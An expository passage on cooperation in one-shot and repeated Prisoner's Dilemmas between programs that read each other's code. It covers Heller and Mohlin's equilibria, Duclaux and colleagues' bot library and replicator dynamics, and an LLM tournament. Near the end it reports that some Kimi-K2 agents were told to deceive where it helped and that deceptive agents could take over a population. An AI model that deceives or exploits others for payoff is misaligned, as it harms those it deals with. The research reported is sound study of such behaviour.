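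Two older explanations of cooperation between strangers fail when there are even a few committed players. One is contagious equilibria, in which everyone cooperates until somebody defects against them and then defects forever, so a single defection eventually ends cooperation for all. If one player in a large population always defects, the others must assume that defection is already spreading, even if they have not yet met a defector, so they have no reason to cooperate.

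Belief-free equilibria make each player indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so they are willing to reward good records and punish bad ones. When the population includes committed players, a record also helps predict the partner's next action. If the gain from defecting depends on that action, players are no longer indifferent.

The perfect equilibria depend on whether defection is more tempting against a cooperator or against a defector. If it is more tempting against a cooperator, Heller and Mohlin find that universal defection is the only perfect equilibrium, under a mild condition that rules out everyone behaving identically. In this case, a player who always defects does well because others prefer to defect against partners who seem likely to cooperate.

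If defection is more tempting against a defector and players see k past actions, with k at least two, cooperation survives with essentially one pattern of behavior. Players cooperate after seeing no defections and defect after seeing two or more, while some defect and others cooperate after seeing exactly one. If nobody punished a single defection, players could profit by defecting occasionally, since two defections would rarely appear in the same sample. If everybody punished it, each defection would lead to k more on average, and cooperation would break down.

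Heller and Mohlin consider a game with payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for exploiting a cooperator and −3 for being exploited. Each player sees two of their partner's past actions, and committed players cooperate or defect with equal probability. A partner with one observed defection is a committed player with probability 1/3, and so defects with probability 1/6. The expected gain from defecting against this partner is 3 · 1/6 + 1 · 5/6 = 4/3. But two future partners, on average, will see the defection, and if a fraction q of players punish it, the expected loss is 2 · q · 4 = 8q. The gain and loss are equal when q = 1/6, so one player in six punishes a single defection. If the fraction starts slightly higher or lower, it returns to 1/6.

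Recurring deviations therefore determine how forgiving the players are, which execution errors could not do for programs that simulate each other. However, the payoffs used for the program games lie exactly on Heller and Mohlin's dividing line, because a player gains 1 by defecting whatever the partner does. Cooperation is still a perfect equilibrium on this line, but many strategies support it. Only defection is evolutionarily stable, meaning it can withstand a small group of players who deviate together.

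Players with these payoffs do better if they see less of a partner's past. Suppose they learn only whether each of the partner's past games ended in mutual cooperation or in conflict, meaning that at least one player defected, but not who defected. Defecting against a cooperator then adds a conflict to a player's record, but defecting against a defector doesn't change the record, because that game would have counted as a conflict anyway. This gives players a reason to treat cooperators and defectors differently, and cooperation becomes evolutionarily stable. The result holds whenever the gain from exploiting a cooperator is less than half of the cooperator's loss, and here the gain is 1 and the loss is 3.

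### Equilibria and evolution in a published library

Duclaux and colleagues calculated the equilibria and the replicator dynamics for their eight-program library when every program can read its opponent's code. The equilibria form three groups. In the first, the programs always cooperate. The second contains a single equilibrium, in which players mix CooperateBot with two of the simulation-based programs, OBot and EBot, and both programs cooperate in 11 out of 18 games. In the third, the programs always defect.

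Every fully cooperative equilibrium gives FairBot a probability of at least 1/9 for each player, and no other program appears in all of them. The other programs that can appear are CooperateBot, with probability z, and GuardBot, with probability v. z can be at most 2/3, because otherwise DefectBot would earn more than 3. OBot cooperates with CooperateBot, so GuardBot cooperates with OBot, but OBot defects against GuardBot. OBot therefore earns 1 + 2z + 3v, which also can't exceed 3, so 2z + 3v can be at most 2. Under these two limits, z + v is largest when z = 2/3 and v = 2/9, which leaves 1/9 for FairBot.

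To study the dynamics, Duclaux and colleagues drew 1,000 starting populations at random for each of four libraries and let successful programs spread, without further mistakes.

| Library | Populations that reached full cooperation |
|---|---|
| Seven programs (without CupodBot) | 100% |
| Eight programs | 100% |
| Ten programs (two "trolls" added) | 97.5% |
| Twelve programs (CIMCIC and DIMDID also added) | 100% |

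In the eight-program library, 955 of the populations ended with a mixture of FairBot, CooperateBot and GuardBot, and 8 ended with FairBot alone. These three programs cooperate with one another, so selection stops once only they remain. FairBot's final share ranged from 15% to 100%.

The troll that disrupted cooperation in the ten-program library cooperates with every program except FairBot, so DefectBot can exploit it but FairBot cannot cooperate with it. In 23 of the 1,000 populations, every program was still defecting when the longest simulations stopped. Adding CIMCIC, another proof-based cooperator, restored full cooperation because the troll does not defect against it. The result for eight programs falls slightly, to 95.9%, if certain proofs of unknown length fit within FairBot's budget.

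Populations can get stuck near defection because a rare FairBot gains only when it meets another one. If one program in a million is a FairBot and the rest are DefectBots, FairBots need about 500,000 units of time to become common. One unit is the time it takes a program that earns 1 more than average to grow by a factor of e. Random starting populations are rarely so close to defection, so they make cooperation look easier to reach than it is when almost every program is a DefectBot.

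The simulations also lack PrudentBot and recurring mistakes. PrudentBot could invade any of the final mixtures in which CooperateBots outnumber GuardBots by more than two to one. A trickle of DefectBots would gradually remove CooperateBots, so the final shares that Duclaux and colleagues report would keep changing.

### What people and language models submit

Predictions about which program wins therefore need data on what players actually write. Some of the programs in the library come from a tournament on the website LessWrong in which entries could read each other's source code. Alex Mennen posted the results in 2013. These programs show that people submit odd strategies on purpose, but a list of entries does not show what people submit by mistake.

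In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write the programs. They first tested whether models can read strategies, by giving them the code of 239 human-written strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asking them to predict whether each one would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% when random strings replaced every name in the code. Models made more mistakes on strategies that use random numbers. SignalBots could easily tolerate an error rate of about one in eight, provided that nobody designs a defector to be misread.

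Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had pairs of agents, all running the model Kimi-K2, write Python programs to play ten-round matches of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each pair played ten matches, and after each one, both agents saw the other's code and could rewrite their own. Some agents were told simply to maximize their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped.

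The programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards, although the agents writing them still read each other's code between matches. A second model that judged the programs classified only about 10% as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. The programs also became simpler and converged on variants of tit for tat. Under replicator dynamics, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive agents, depending on where it started. In a second game, in which players collect colored coins on a grid, the agents that simply maximized their payoff always took over.

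Over ten rounds, a program can learn about its opponent from its moves, so tit for tat can punish a defection without reading source code. In the one-shot game there is no earlier move to react to, so a program that never reads or runs its opponent can only cooperate or defect regardless of who it is playing. The ten-round results therefore don't show that programs which read code lose out to programs which don't. To find out whether the mistakes favor FairBot or PrudentBot, somebody would have to repeat the experiment with a single round and count how often the agents produce CooperateBots and GuardBots.
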